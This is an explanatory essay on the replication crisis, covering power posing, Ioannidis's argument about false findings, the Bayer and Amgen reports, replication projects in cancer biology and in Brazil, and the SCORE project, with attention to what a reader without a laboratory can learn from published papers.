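# How unreliable published research limits what can be learned by reasoning from it

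## How published findings come to be wrong

Scientists usually build on published findings without testing them again. When someone does retest them, many of the effects disappear or shrink to a fraction of their published size. Methodologists in medicine and psychology have studied this problem closely since the early 2000s, and AI gives it new practical importance. An AI system could in principle read every published paper and reason about them far faster than any laboratory can run experiments. Nearly all its evidence would then come from the literature, so it would need to know how much of the literature it could rely on. A human scholar with a good library and no laboratory has the same problem but works more slowly.

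### Three ways to check a finding

Researchers have used terms such as "reproducibility" and "replication" loosely. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, acknowledges that the Center, a nonprofit that organises large projects to repeat studies, used the name "reproducibility projects" for work that most people would call replication. It defines reproducibility as getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis, robustness as getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses, and replicability as getting a similar result for the same question from new data.

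One famous psychology experiment has undergone all three kinds of check. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported on 42 people who had held either expansive or contracted postures. According to Cuddy's website, the expansive "power poses" made people feel more powerful, raised their testosterone, lowered their cortisol (a stress hormone) and led them to take more risks in a gambling task.

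To test the study's reproducibility, someone would apply the same exclusions and tests to the records of those 42 people and check whether they got the published numbers. Nathan Fosse posted a re-analysis of the original data in a public archive. He labelled it a replication, but Carney later objected to the word because the re-analysis involved no new participants. She also disputed his handling of one outlier, but said that the cortisol effect was significant with or without the outliers.

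Credé and Phillips (2017), in *Revisiting the Power Pose Effect*, tested how robust the original results were by analyzing the data in many plausible ways, varying the rule for outliers, the definition of the outcome and the control variables. Whether the hormone effects appeared, and how large they were, depended heavily on those choices.

To test whether the reported effects of expansive poses would replicate, Ranehill and colleagues (2015) recruited 200 new people. They found no significant effect on testosterone, cortisol or risk-taking, though people in expansive poses again reported feeling more powerful. The protocol differed from the original in some ways, including that participants held each pose for three minutes instead of one and took their instructions from a computer. Ranehill and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference might matter, but they could not tell from the literature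 which one would.

Even the easiest of these checks requires material that is not in the paper. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 teams that tried to reproduce recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. They had difficulty reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded people and built their variables.

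### Effect size, p-values and power

Ranehill's numbers serve to explain three statistical ideas that everything later depends on.

Effect size is how large a difference or relationship is. A common measure for two groups is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among individuals). The expansive group rated its feelings of power 0.245 points higher on a four-point scale, which is a d of 0.34. At that effect size, the average person in the expansive group feels more powerful than about 63% of the other group.

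A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the pose had no effect and the groups differed only by chance. It was 0.017 for feelings of power and 0.162 for testosterone. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The chance that a finding is false also depends on how plausible the idea was beforehand and how the researchers arrived at the p-value, so a p-value of 0.017 does not mean that the finding has a 1.7% chance of being false.

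Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Ranehill and colleagues had more than 95% power to detect effects as large as those the original study had reported, but less power to detect smaller ones. If the true effect of posing on how powerful people feel is 0.34, a study of 200 people split evenly between two groups has about 68% power. A study of 42 people has about 20% power, so about four in five such studies would miss the effect.

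### What share of positive findings are true

In the most cited argument on the subject, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis combined these quantities to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of claimed positive findings that are true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the framework comes from medical testing, where a positive test for a rare disease is often a false alarm even when the test is good, because healthy people far outnumber the sick.

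Suppose researchers in a field test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. Their studies have 20% power, so they detect 40 of the 200 real effects. At the 5% significance threshold, 40 of the 800 false hypotheses also look significant by chance. Half of the field's 80 positive findings are therefore false, even though nobody has done anything wrong.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, writes this in general form. Let R be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested (here 200 to 800, or 0.25), α the significance threshold, and β the chance of missing a real effect, so that power is 1 − β. Then

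PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

and a positive finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R exceeds α. In the example both are exactly 0.05.

He then adds a term for bias, u. It stands for the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, because they chose a convenient subgroup, say, or changed the definition of the outcome. Set u at 0.2. Of the 160 real effects that the studies missed, a fifth (32) now appear as findings, which makes 72 true positives. Of the 760 false hypotheses that had correctly come out negative, 152 appear as findings too, which makes 192 false positives. The share of positive findings that are true drops to 27%. Better-powered studies help less than one might hope:

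| Power | Bias (u) | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 72 | 192 | 27% |
| 80% | 0 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 168 | 192 | 47% |

Ioannidis estimated the PPV, the probability that a positive finding is true, using inputs he thought typical of different kinds of research. It was about 85% for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, about 25% for small early-phase trials, 20% for well-powered exploratory epidemiology, and close to zero for searches through thousands of genes.

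Nobody had observed those inputs, and most critics began with that objection. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, replied within months that the prior probability of a hypothesis is the very thing in question. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular, because the only kinds of study with a PPV above 50% were those Ioannidis had given a prior probability of at least 50%. They traced this to two of his assumptions. He treated every p-value below 0.05 alike, though 0.001 is much stronger evidence than 0.04, and he included a bias term that, even when small, removes most of what a study can contribute.

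Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He also showed that PPV cannot exceed R/(R + u), which is 56% in the example above, however large and precise the studies are. This ceiling tends to confirm the complaint about the bias term, because a fixed u assumes that bias can produce a p-value of one in a million as easily as one of 0.04. That is implausible when the bias comes from a researcher trying a few extra analyses, but quite realistic when it comes from a contaminated sample or an invented dataset, so the right value of u depends on which kind of error is common in a field.

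Ioannidis also held that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields because many teams chase the same question. If five teams each test the 1,000 hypotheses above without bias, and a hypothesis counts as a discovery once any team gets a significant result, the share of true discoveries falls from 50% to 43%. Goodman and Greenland objected, correctly, that the PPV of each single study does not change, but the share still falls because readers hear only about the teams that got a significant result.

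In *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, Jager and Leek (2013) tried to replace the assumptions with data, collecting 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals. Significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when no effect exists, but bunch near zero when the effect is real. Jager and Leek used the mixture of these patterns to estimate that 14% of the reported positives were false. This is close to the figure of about 15% that Ioannidis's own estimate implies for large trials. They disagree more with Ioannidis about epidemiology, where they estimated 11% for the one specialist journal in their sample.

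But their method can mistake false findings for true ones if researchers try several analyses and report the smallest p-value, because the p-values of false findings then also bunch near zero. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) calls their work the most promising attempt so far, and adds a model of selection to estimate how many tests would have been significant before anyone picked among them.

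Replication projects address the dispute over inputs more directly, by repeating a sample of studies and counting how many replicate. They need no guess about R or u, and their results have mostly been closer to Ioannidis's than to Jager and Leek's. For instance, Tyner and colleagues (2026) replicated 49% of 164 papers in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. A replication rate is still not a PPV, because a replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in some way that matters. López-Nicolás and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often provide too little information to settle a claim.

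### Why real effects look too large

The published size of a real effect can be badly wrong. Suppose the true effect of posing on feelings of power is a d of 0.34, the value Ranehill and colleagues measured. In a study of 42 people, the observed d has to reach about 0.62 before p drops below 0.05, so an accurate estimate would not be statistically significant. The result is significant only when chance pushes the estimate to nearly twice the true effect or beyond, and the average estimate among significant studies is about 0.8, more than double the true effect.

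Larger studies inflate effects much less. With 200 people, an estimate has to reach only about 0.28 to be significant, which is below the true value, and the average significant estimate is about 0.42. Inflation therefore depends mainly on power, and a reader who knows the sample size can guess roughly how much to reduce an estimate. But the right reduction can be all the way to zero. Ioannidis imagines a literature in which 60 nutrients are each reported to raise the risk of a cancer by 20% to 40%, when none of them has any effect and the published effect sizes measure only the field's bias.

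### Where errors come from, and which ones a reader can see

Chance alone accounts for the 40 false positives in the unbiased example. Five other sources add to them: selection, analytic flexibility, honest mistakes, faulty materials and fabrication. For someone who can read but cannot experiment, it matters most whether an error is visible. A reader could in principle find a visible error from the published text, figures and data, while finding an invisible one takes new data or the original materials. Chance errors are invisible. A small sample is a warning, but a reader cannot tell a lucky result from 42 people apart from a correct one.

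Selection works mostly through publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published and null results to stay unpublished. Tyner and colleagues recorded every claim they could identify in 200 papers, significant or not, and found that 89.6% were significant. Without bias, the imaginary field above would get significant results in 8% of its tests, and even a field that tested only true hypotheses with 80% power would get them in 80%. Readers can't see the missing null results in any one paper, but they can find the surplus of significant results by counting across many. Editors can also select for other reasons. According to Cuddy's website, the 2010 paper originally contained a second study, on feelings of power, and the editor had it dropped as "just another replication".

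Analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among analyses after seeing the data, raises the rate of false positives. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) identifies choices in interpreting the research question, turning concepts into variables, cleaning the data and picking a model. When independent analysts reanalysed the original data from 100 published studies, the mean effect size fell from d = 0.73 to d = 0.49. The original researchers may have leaned towards large effects, or the new analysts towards small ones.

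Readers rarely learn which choices lay behind a particular paper, but for power posing there is a first-hand account. Fortune (2016) reported that Carney, a co-author of the research, posted a statement on 25 September 2016 saying she no longer believed the effects were real. In the full text, published in Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author*, she describes how the team ran about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect on risk-taking along the way. Testing at each of those four points and stopping at the first success raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to roughly 10%. One standard test for risk-taking gave a p-value of 0.052 and another gave 0.05, and the team reported the smaller. They also asked many questions about feelings of power and kept the ones that "worked". Carney wrote that at the time she had seen checking as they went as a way to save money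 and had not thought of it as manipulation.

Readers of the 2010 paper could not have known about the discarded questions or the repeated checks, but they could have found another flaw that Carney lists, because it was in the design. Participants learned straight after the gamble whether they had won two dollars, and winning raises testosterone. Those who gambled more would have won more, so the hormone result might reflect winning rather than posture. She thinks this should have been evident in 2010 but became obvious only in hindsight, which suggests that even visible errors can go unnoticed for years.

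A reader may catch an honest mistake such as an average that does not match its own table, but not one made while cleaning data that the authors never released. Faulty materials are usually impossible to detect from the paper. If a laboratory's cells are not the type on the label, or its antibody binds to the wrong protein, the experiment yields clean, consistent data about the wrong cells or protein. Another laboratory that buys the same antibody may replicate the result, so a finding can be replicable and still be false. Readers can sometimes detect fabricated data from impossible numbers or duplicated images, but a careful forger can avoid both.

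Some errors that are invisible in a single paper become visible in a collection. In response to Ranehill's failed replication, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reviewed 33 successful studies of expansive posture. Simmons and Simonsohn (2017), in *Power Posing: P-Curving the Evidence*, pointed out that 33 successes mean little if researchers publish only successes. Without collecting new data, they examined how the significant p-values were distributed, using much the same reasoning that Jager and Leek had applied to medicine. Carney accepted the analysis as showing no effect. Cuddy still disputes that reading and points to six meta-analyses (statistical combinations of the results of several studies) that have appeared since.

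## Attempts to repeat preclinical experiments: Bayer, Amgen, cancer biology and Brazil

Preclinical research is laboratory work on cells and animals that comes before trials in people. Drug companies use it to choose targets, the molecules in the body that a drug might act on. A company that trusts a false finding can spend years developing a useless drug, so many companies repeat the key experiments before they invest. Scientists at Bayer in 2011 and at Amgen in 2012 reported how often their repeat experiments had confirmed the original findings.

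### The reports from Bayer and Amgen

At Bayer, 23 heads of laboratories answered a questionnaire about 67 projects from the previous four years, 47 of them in cancer research. Bayer's own data fully agreed with the published data in about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, discrepancies delayed the work considerably or, more often, ended it. Some discrepancies appeared even when Bayer's scientists copied the published procedure exactly.

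Amgen's cancer researchers spent about a decade trying to confirm findings that the company hoped to build on, including those of 53 papers they regarded as landmarks. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reports that they confirmed the findings of six of the 53 (11%). When the team, led by Begley, could not reproduce a finding, it tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials with them and repeat the experiment under their direction, occasionally in their own laboratory.

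These figures measure something slightly different from replication rates, although people often quote them as such. Bayer counted projects, and a project can rest on several papers. Amgen deliberately chose papers that described something completely new, and such claims have a lower prior probability than most. Its scientists also tested the findings in additional experimental models, and Begley and Ellis define a "non-reproduced" finding as one not robust enough to drive a drug-development programme. A result that held up in the original cells but not in others could therefore count as non-reproduced. That rule is sensible for a company choosing where to invest, but it mixes whether a finding replicates with how widely it applies.

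Neither company disclosed which papers it had tested. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, point out that the two articles, cited over 4,000 times between them, neither formally define reproducibility nor describe how the companies repeated the experiments. The reports are therefore not reproducible themselves, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular failure was the fault of the original laboratory or of the company, or how Amgen decided that a paper was a landmark. Begley and Ellis acknowledge that the two samples may overlap.

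The criticism weakens the exact percentages more than the general conclusion. Both companies had reason to want the findings to be true, because they meant to build drugs on them. Other groups have had similar experiences. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) note in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that the ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model in which earlier research had reported benefits, and none worked. A programme that repeated 12 studies of spinal cord injury clearly replicated two.

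It is unclear whether a careful reader could have picked out the six studies that Amgen confirmed. Begley and Ellis write that the researchers in those studies had paid close attention to controls, reagents and investigator bias, and had described their complete data. In the other studies, the people analyzing the data often knew which samples had received the treatment, and investigators frequently presented the result of a single experiment. Readers can see some of these differences in a paper. But Begley and Ellis give no counts and do not mention anyone rating the papers before the replication results were known, so hindsight may have exaggerated the differences.

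Reputation would have been a poor guide. Amgen's figures, grouped by journal impact factor (roughly, how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles), are these:

| Journal impact factor | Papers | Mean citations if not confirmed | Mean citations if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 | 21 | 248 | 231 |
| 5 to 19 | 32 | 169 | 13 |

In the lower group, the papers that Amgen could not confirm had on average 13 times as many citations as those it confirmed. One paper with 1,909 citations widens that gap, and averages based on six confirmed papers are unreliable, but nothing in the table supports trusting a paper because others cite it. Some of the unconfirmed papers had started whole fields, in which hundreds of later publications extended the original observation without testing it. Some had also led to clinical trials.

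### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

Between 2013 and 2020 the Center for Open Science and Science Exchange, which arranges outsourced laboratory work, tried to repeat published cancer biology experiments openly, as the companies had done in private. They selected 53 of the most cited and most read cancer biology papers of 2010 to 2012, all but three from the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families of journals. They chose 193 experiments from these papers, mostly ones that supported a paper's main conclusions. The journal eLife reviewed each protocol and analysis plan before the laboratory work began. When judging the completed studies, its reviewers were asked to disregard whether the replication had succeeded. The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

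Those 50 experiments yielded 158 effects that Errington and colleagues could compare with the originals. The original authors had interpreted 136 of these effects as positive and 22 as null. For the 97 positive effects whose sizes could be compared, the median, measured as a standardised difference like Cohen's d, fell 85%, from 2.96 in the originals to 0.43 in the replications. An effect of 2.96 puts the average treated sample beyond 99.8% of untreated ones, while an effect of 0.43 puts it beyond 67%.

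Small samples could explain much of the drop, as they could for power posing. The median sample size for the original effects was eight. With two groups of four, the observed d has to reach 1.73 to be significant, four times the median d in the replications. But a reader could not have used the sample sizes to predict which effects would disappear.

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a replication has succeeded, so Errington and colleagues combined five tests and counted an effect as replicated if it passed at least three. By that rule, 40% of the positive effects (39 of 97) and 80% of the null effects (12 of 15) replicated. These rates exclude effects that the original papers reported only as images.

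Among replications of positive effects whose original results were numerical, 79% pointed in the same direction as the original, when chance alone would give 50%. Only 43% were also statistically significant, against the 87% Errington and colleagues would have expected if the original effects were accurate. Just 3% were as large as the original. So the published effect sizes were mostly wrong, but many of the effects may still exist. With 12 samples, the median for the replications, a true effect of 0.43 would reach significance only about one time in ten.

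The 80% replication rate for null effects doesn't establish that those effects are absent, because two small experiments can easily miss the same real effect. When Errington and colleagues pooled each original null result with its replication, five of the 15 combined results were statistically significant. They give the example that a small study finding no significant toxicity can create misplaced confidence in a drug's safety.

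The size of the original effect was the most useful clue in the original papers to whether a result would replicate. Only 12% of the positive effects in animals were significant again in the same direction, compared with 54% of those in cells and other non-animal systems. But the original effects in animals were also smaller (a median of 1.61 against 3.65), and Errington and colleagues concluded that original effect size was a better predictor than the use of animals. Larger original effects also tended to be larger in the replications, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order).

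They could not test the signs of care that Begley and Ellis had described, because the original papers hardly ever mentioned these signs. Across 15 animal experiments, none of the original papers reported blinding, which means keeping the people who take measurements from knowing which animals were treated. One reported assigning animals to groups at random, and none reported choosing the sample size in advance. Specialists did not predict the results well either. According to Akst, in *Preclinical Cancer Studies Not as Reproducible as Thought*, 196 scientists gave six mouse experiments an average 75% chance of success, and all six failed.

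### What the papers left out

The project never finished 143 of its 193 experiments, and for someone who has only the papers, the reasons are at least as informative as the results. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team tried to write a complete protocol for each experiment from the paper and its supplements, but could not do so for any of them without asking the original authors for more information.

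For 17 experiments, the team needed only a few clarifications, such as reagent catalogue numbers or the cell density at a certain step. For 39, it rated the need for clarification as strong or extreme. One paper in the worst group didn't state how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, on which days they took measurements, or how they calculated the ratios they reported.

The data were even scarcer, with at least some publicly available for only four of the 193 experiments. On request, authors shared raw data for another 31 and summary figures for 27, but nothing for the remaining 131 (68%). The team often had to estimate averages by measuring the heights of bars in the published graphs. For 53 experiments, the papers contained only representative images or graphs. In about a fifth of the cases where authors gave the outcome of a statistical test, the team could not work out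 which test they had used. A reader therefore could not have checked the reproducibility or robustness of most of these results, let alone their replicability.

The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32% they were no help at all or did not reply. One answered a request for protocol details by writing that "a standard procedure was used". But in a study of how the protein caveolin-1 affects the tissue around tumours, where several strains of mice fitted the published description, the authors supplied the stock numbers of the right ones. They also shared the results of a further test they had left out of the paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

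Even complete protocols often failed in the laboratory. Of the 76 experiments that the team started, 51 needed changes, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. In one experiment, the researchers implanted mice with cancer cells engineered to glow, so that they could begin treatment once a tumour reached a certain brightness. The mice developed the disease, but the researchers could detect no glow. They solved this by selecting brighter cells and running a pilot study to find new timings. In another experiment, on brain tumours, at least 80% of the cells had to carry an added gene before the main test could begin. The team never reached that level, even with new cells and advice from the original authors, and gave up, so the original claim remains untested.

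Delays raised costs, and the team dropped some workable experiments at an early stage to pay for others that were further along, so an abandoned experiment doesn't always indicate a gap in the paper. One group spent more than a year negotiating the transfer of a single piece of DNA that the original authors had agreed to share, and the replicators eventually made it themselves.

When a paper omits a detail of its methods, such as how many cells went into each mouse, a reader can notice the omission but cannot tell what the detail was or whether it matters. Among the experiments the project completed, Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between replication success and either the quality of the authors' clarifications or their sharing of materials. This weakly suggests that poor documentation did not cause most of the failures. But the evidence is inconclusive, because the experiments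 with the worst documentation may have dropped out before anyone could test them.

### Replicating from the published description alone

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative came closer to testing what the papers themselves contain. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) reports its attempts to repeat experiments that used one of three common methods: the MTT assay, which uses a dye to estimate how many cells are alive; RT-PCR, which measures how active a gene is; and the elevated plus maze, a test of anxiety in rodents. The team searched papers from 1998 to 2017 with mostly Brazilian authors and picked at random from the experiments that met its criteria, instead of choosing famous ones. It took the first statistically significant comparison in each paper, provided that the result appeared in the title or abstract, all the materials could be bought, and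 a replication would cost less than about $1,300.

The coordinators copied the paper's methods into a draft protocol and left gaps where details were missing. Up to three laboratories then filled the gaps independently, without seeing the paper or its results. The coordinators wrote to the original authors but kept the answers out of the protocols. They explain in *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?* (eLife) that they wanted to know how often laboratories could replicate a finding "based solely on the information contained in published articles".

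In all, 56 laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. A committee that had not seen the results judged 90 of these valid, covering 45 experiments. The team had chosen five criteria in advance:

| Criterion | Experiments that met it |
|---|---|
| The original effect lies within the range that the replications predict for a new study | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| At least half of the laboratories considered their replication a success | 19 of 45 (42%) |
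| The combined replication effect lies within the original's 95% confidence interval | 13 of 45 (29%) |
| At least half of the replications are significant in the original direction | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| The combined replication effect is significant in the original direction | 9 of 45 (20%) |

An earlier version of the study, based on slightly more replications, gave a range of 15–45%. The replication rate depends more on the choice of criterion than on such revisions, but it also depends on which experiments are included and how the data are analyzed. When the team varied all three, the rate ranged from 0 to 78%, with a median of 25%.

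The effects shrank about as much as in the cancer project. The two groups differed by 80% in the median original experiment and by 8% in the median replication. The ratio between the groups was typically 1.71 times as large in the original as in its replications. The abstract describes the ratios in the replications as 58% lower. This seems to be a slip that readers can catch with a calculator, because dividing by 1.71 leaves 58% of the original ratio, a reduction of about 42%.

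Some failures may be the fault of the replications. Measurements varied more in the replications than in the originals, especially for RT-PCR, where the typical spread relative to the average was almost four times as large. The replicating laboratories may have been less skilled, or the original authors may have understated the variation by removing outliers or mislabelling error bars. The greater variation left some replications with too little statistical power, but low power explains only part of the result. Among the 35 experiments that still had at least 80% power, between 26% and 38% replicated, depending on which of three criteria the team used.

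Laboratories working from the same published description also disagreed with one another. The difference between an original result and a replication was typically only 1.21 times the difference between two replications of the same experiment. None of the replicating laboratories knew the original result or had a reason to want a particular answer, so their disagreements probably came from differences in experimental conditions and handling. The coordinators told eLife they had expected publication bias and analytic flexibility to matter most, as in psychology, but came to think technical complexity was partly responsible. The larger difference between originals and replications is still consistent with selection in the published literature.

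Laboratories departed from their registered protocol in 95% of replications, most often because the cells or animals behaved unexpectedly. Many reported that they could not have foreseen the problem without having worked with that cell or animal model. Better documentation could therefore help a reader only to a limited extent, because some of the missing information is practical experience that the original authors may never have thought to write down.

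The Brazilian team looked for features of the original studies that correlated with successful replication. Researchers' advance predictions correlated with the strength of the evidence in the replications (a rank correlation of 0.46). Effects shrank less in MTT experiments and in those whose original measurements varied little, and more in experiments that researchers had expected to be technically difficult. Journal impact factor and university ranking did not predict success. Experiments by senior authors who published a lot replicated somewhat less well (−0.31), but a reviewer in eLife's *Peer review process* points out that this correlation weakens to −0.18 when replication is measured by effect sizes instead of the strength of the evidence.

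These clues are weak. The team tested many features on 45 experiments and warns that most of the correlations could be due to chance. In the maze experiments, effects shrank more when the original authors had reported precautions against bias, such as blinding, which is the opposite of what one would expect. That comparison included only 14 experiments, and the team thinks the result is probably a fluke. Still, neither project supports using such precautions to pick out reliable findings, given this result and the near-absence of precautions in the cancer papers.

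When success means a significant result in the original direction, the Brazilian project's replication rate was 20%, less than half the cancer project's 43%. The difference can't be confidently credited to the help that the cancer project received from original authors, because that project also used more professional laboratories and chose highly cited papers, and nobody has run a comparable study of another country. The Brazilian rate may also understate the reliability of the papers as a whole. The first significant comparison in a paper is often a preliminary experiment or a low dose, so a failure to replicate it does not necessarily undermine the main conclusion.

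### How many false positives are acceptable

Kane and Kimmelman argue that whether a field needs stricter standards when half or more of its positive findings do not replicate depends on what the findings are for. They compare preclinical research to a diagnostic test that sorts ideas for treatments. A prominent publication is a positive result, a signal that the idea deserves further work. A doctor may accept many false alarms from a screening test if a better test follows, and for drugs the better test is a clinical trial.

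Kane and Kimmelman estimate the positive predictive value of this test from the cancer project. Of its 17 published replication studies, eLife's editors judged that five had reproduced important parts of the original paper, six had given mixed results, two were impossible to interpret, and four had failed. Counting half of the mixed results as successes gives eight out of 17, or 47%. Counting every planned but unfinished study as a failure lowers this to eight out of 50, or 16%. They treat 16% as a lower bound, reasoning that laboratories with doubts about their own work may have been less willing to cooperate. The bound is very low because many of the unfinished studies ended for lack of money or materials, without testing the original claims.

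The strength of the evidence from a positive result is its likelihood ratio, how many times more often the test gives a positive result for a true idea than for a false one. It connects the odds before and after the result:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Kane and Kimmelman assume that 10% of the ideas tested are true, or odds of 1 to 9. If 47% of the positive results are true, the likelihood ratio is about 8, which they class as moderate evidence. If only 16% are true, the ratio is 1.7, which is weak. If 30% of the ideas were true to begin with, and 47% of the positive results were true, the ratio would be about 2, which is also weak. A field that starts with a larger share of true ideas but ends with the same share of true findings has learned less from its experiments.

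To see why false positives might be acceptable, suppose that laboratories test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Kane and Kimmelman also assume that 99% of the negative results are correct. With a positive predictive value of 47%, the laboratories advance 196 ideas, of which 92 are true, and drop 804, of which 8 are true. Later trials can eliminate the 104 false leads, but probably nobody will return to the eight true ideas that were dropped. Stricter standards would reduce the false leads, but they would require larger samples, so laboratories could test fewer ideas with the same money and animals. Missing a treatment would do the most harm in neglected diseases and childhood cancers, where few other teams are likely to try the same idea.

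The argument depends heavily on the 99%, which nobody has measured. Replication projects choose papers with positive findings, and Kane and Kimmelman cite an estimate that researchers eventually publish only 58% of animal studies. About 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development never reach the market, and each failure uses up money, animals and the goodwill of patients. Many fail for reasons no laboratory could have foreseen, but a trial based on a finding that was never true in the laboratory teaches researchers little.

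A reviewer of Kane and Kimmelman's article objected that many of the cancer papers described features of tumours or chemical signals inside cells rather than testing treatments. One such finding may contribute to many treatments or to none. The reviewer also doubted that journal editors choose papers for their clinical promise rather than for novelty or the prestige of the research group. Kane and Kimmelman accept that the comparison does not fit every paper. It fits best when researchers test a drug on animals and then decide whether to try it on people.

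A drug company can test the 196 positive findings before relying on them, but a reader without a laboratory has to use them as untested premises, so errors accumulate. If a conclusion depends on three independent findings, each with a 47% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 10%.

Readers can still follow the advice Kane and Kimmelman give everyone, never to interpret a preclinical study in isolation. With a likelihood ratio of 8, a positive paper raises the probability that an idea is true from 10% to 47%, or from 50% to 89%. A second, equally strong paper would raise the 10% idea to 88% if the two papers were independent. They may not be, because two groups may share a contaminated cell line or a faulty antibody, or may each have published the one experiment that worked. Bayer's scientists found no significant correlation between the number of independent groups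 that had published on a target and success in Bayer's own laboratories.

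## The SCORE project: testing claims from the social and behavioural sciences

Repeating a psychology experiment often takes little more than volunteers and a computer, so social scientists have been able to run more replications than cancer biologists. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports that 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and that the replications found effects half as large. According to *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), 11 of 18 economics experiments replicated (61%). Another team repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the effects across all 21 averaged about half their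 original size. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) estimates that, for the findings that were true, the effects were 71% as large as published. If the false findings had no effect, these figures imply that about seven in ten of the 21 findings were true but exaggerated.

SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) covered many fields. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for it, hoping to find automated ways to judge which findings to rely on. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, who had the idea while working at DARPA, envisioned a kind of credit score for science. To test such a score, the organisers needed many claims whose reliability they had measured directly. Starting in 2019, 865 researchers worked on claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009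 and 2018. They released the main results in April 2026, in separate studies of replicability, reproducibility and robustness.

### About half of the papers replicated

Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, all positive findings. If success means a significant result in the original direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. (A paper with several claims could count as a partial success.) In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and most of the rest showed no significant effect. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10 (from about 0.52 to 0.20 in Cohen's d).

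Psychology, where much of the debate began, did no worse than its neighbours:

| Field | Papers tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size between such small groups. The kind of data made little difference either. Replications succeeded for 48% of papers when they collected new data and 51% when they used existing datasets, such as government statistics.

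The organisers drew the papers at random from well-regarded journals, but teams attempted only the replications they had the money and expertise to do. They started on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers. The more expensive studies could plausibly have replicated better or worse.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria for success, and the replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on which one they used. To see how this happens, imagine a pair of studies with the project's median values. The original study found a correlation of 0.25 in 206 people, and the replication found 0.10 in 545 people. The table applies seven of the criteria to this pair. (A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects compatible with a study's data.)

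| The replication succeeds if | Papers that passed | Imaginary pair |
|---|---|---|
| the two studies combined show a significant effect | 75% | passes (combined correlation 0.14) |
| it does not rule out an effect that the original had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | passes |
| its effect lies in the range that the original predicts for a new study of that size | 51% | just passes (0.09 to 0.39) |
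| its effect is significant in the original direction | 49% | passes (p = 0.02) |
| its effect lies within the original's confidence interval | 39% | fails (0.12 to 0.37) |
| its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35% | fails |
| the original effect lies within its confidence interval | 29% | fails (0.02 to 0.18) |

The replication supports the claim that a relationship exists but contradicts the original estimate of its size, so whether it counts as successful depends on which of these a criterion measures. Combining the two studies is the most lenient approach, because it reuses original results that Tyner and colleagues chose because they were positive. In the example, the combined effect would have stayed significant even if the replication had found a correlation of only 0.01.

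The last criterion in the table is harder to meet when the replication is more precise. If the replication had found the same correlation of 0.10 in only 50 people, its confidence interval would have run from −0.18 to 0.37. That range includes the original 0.25, so the replication would have passed, even though its p-value would have been 0.49. A replication can also fail this criterion by finding a much larger effect than the original.

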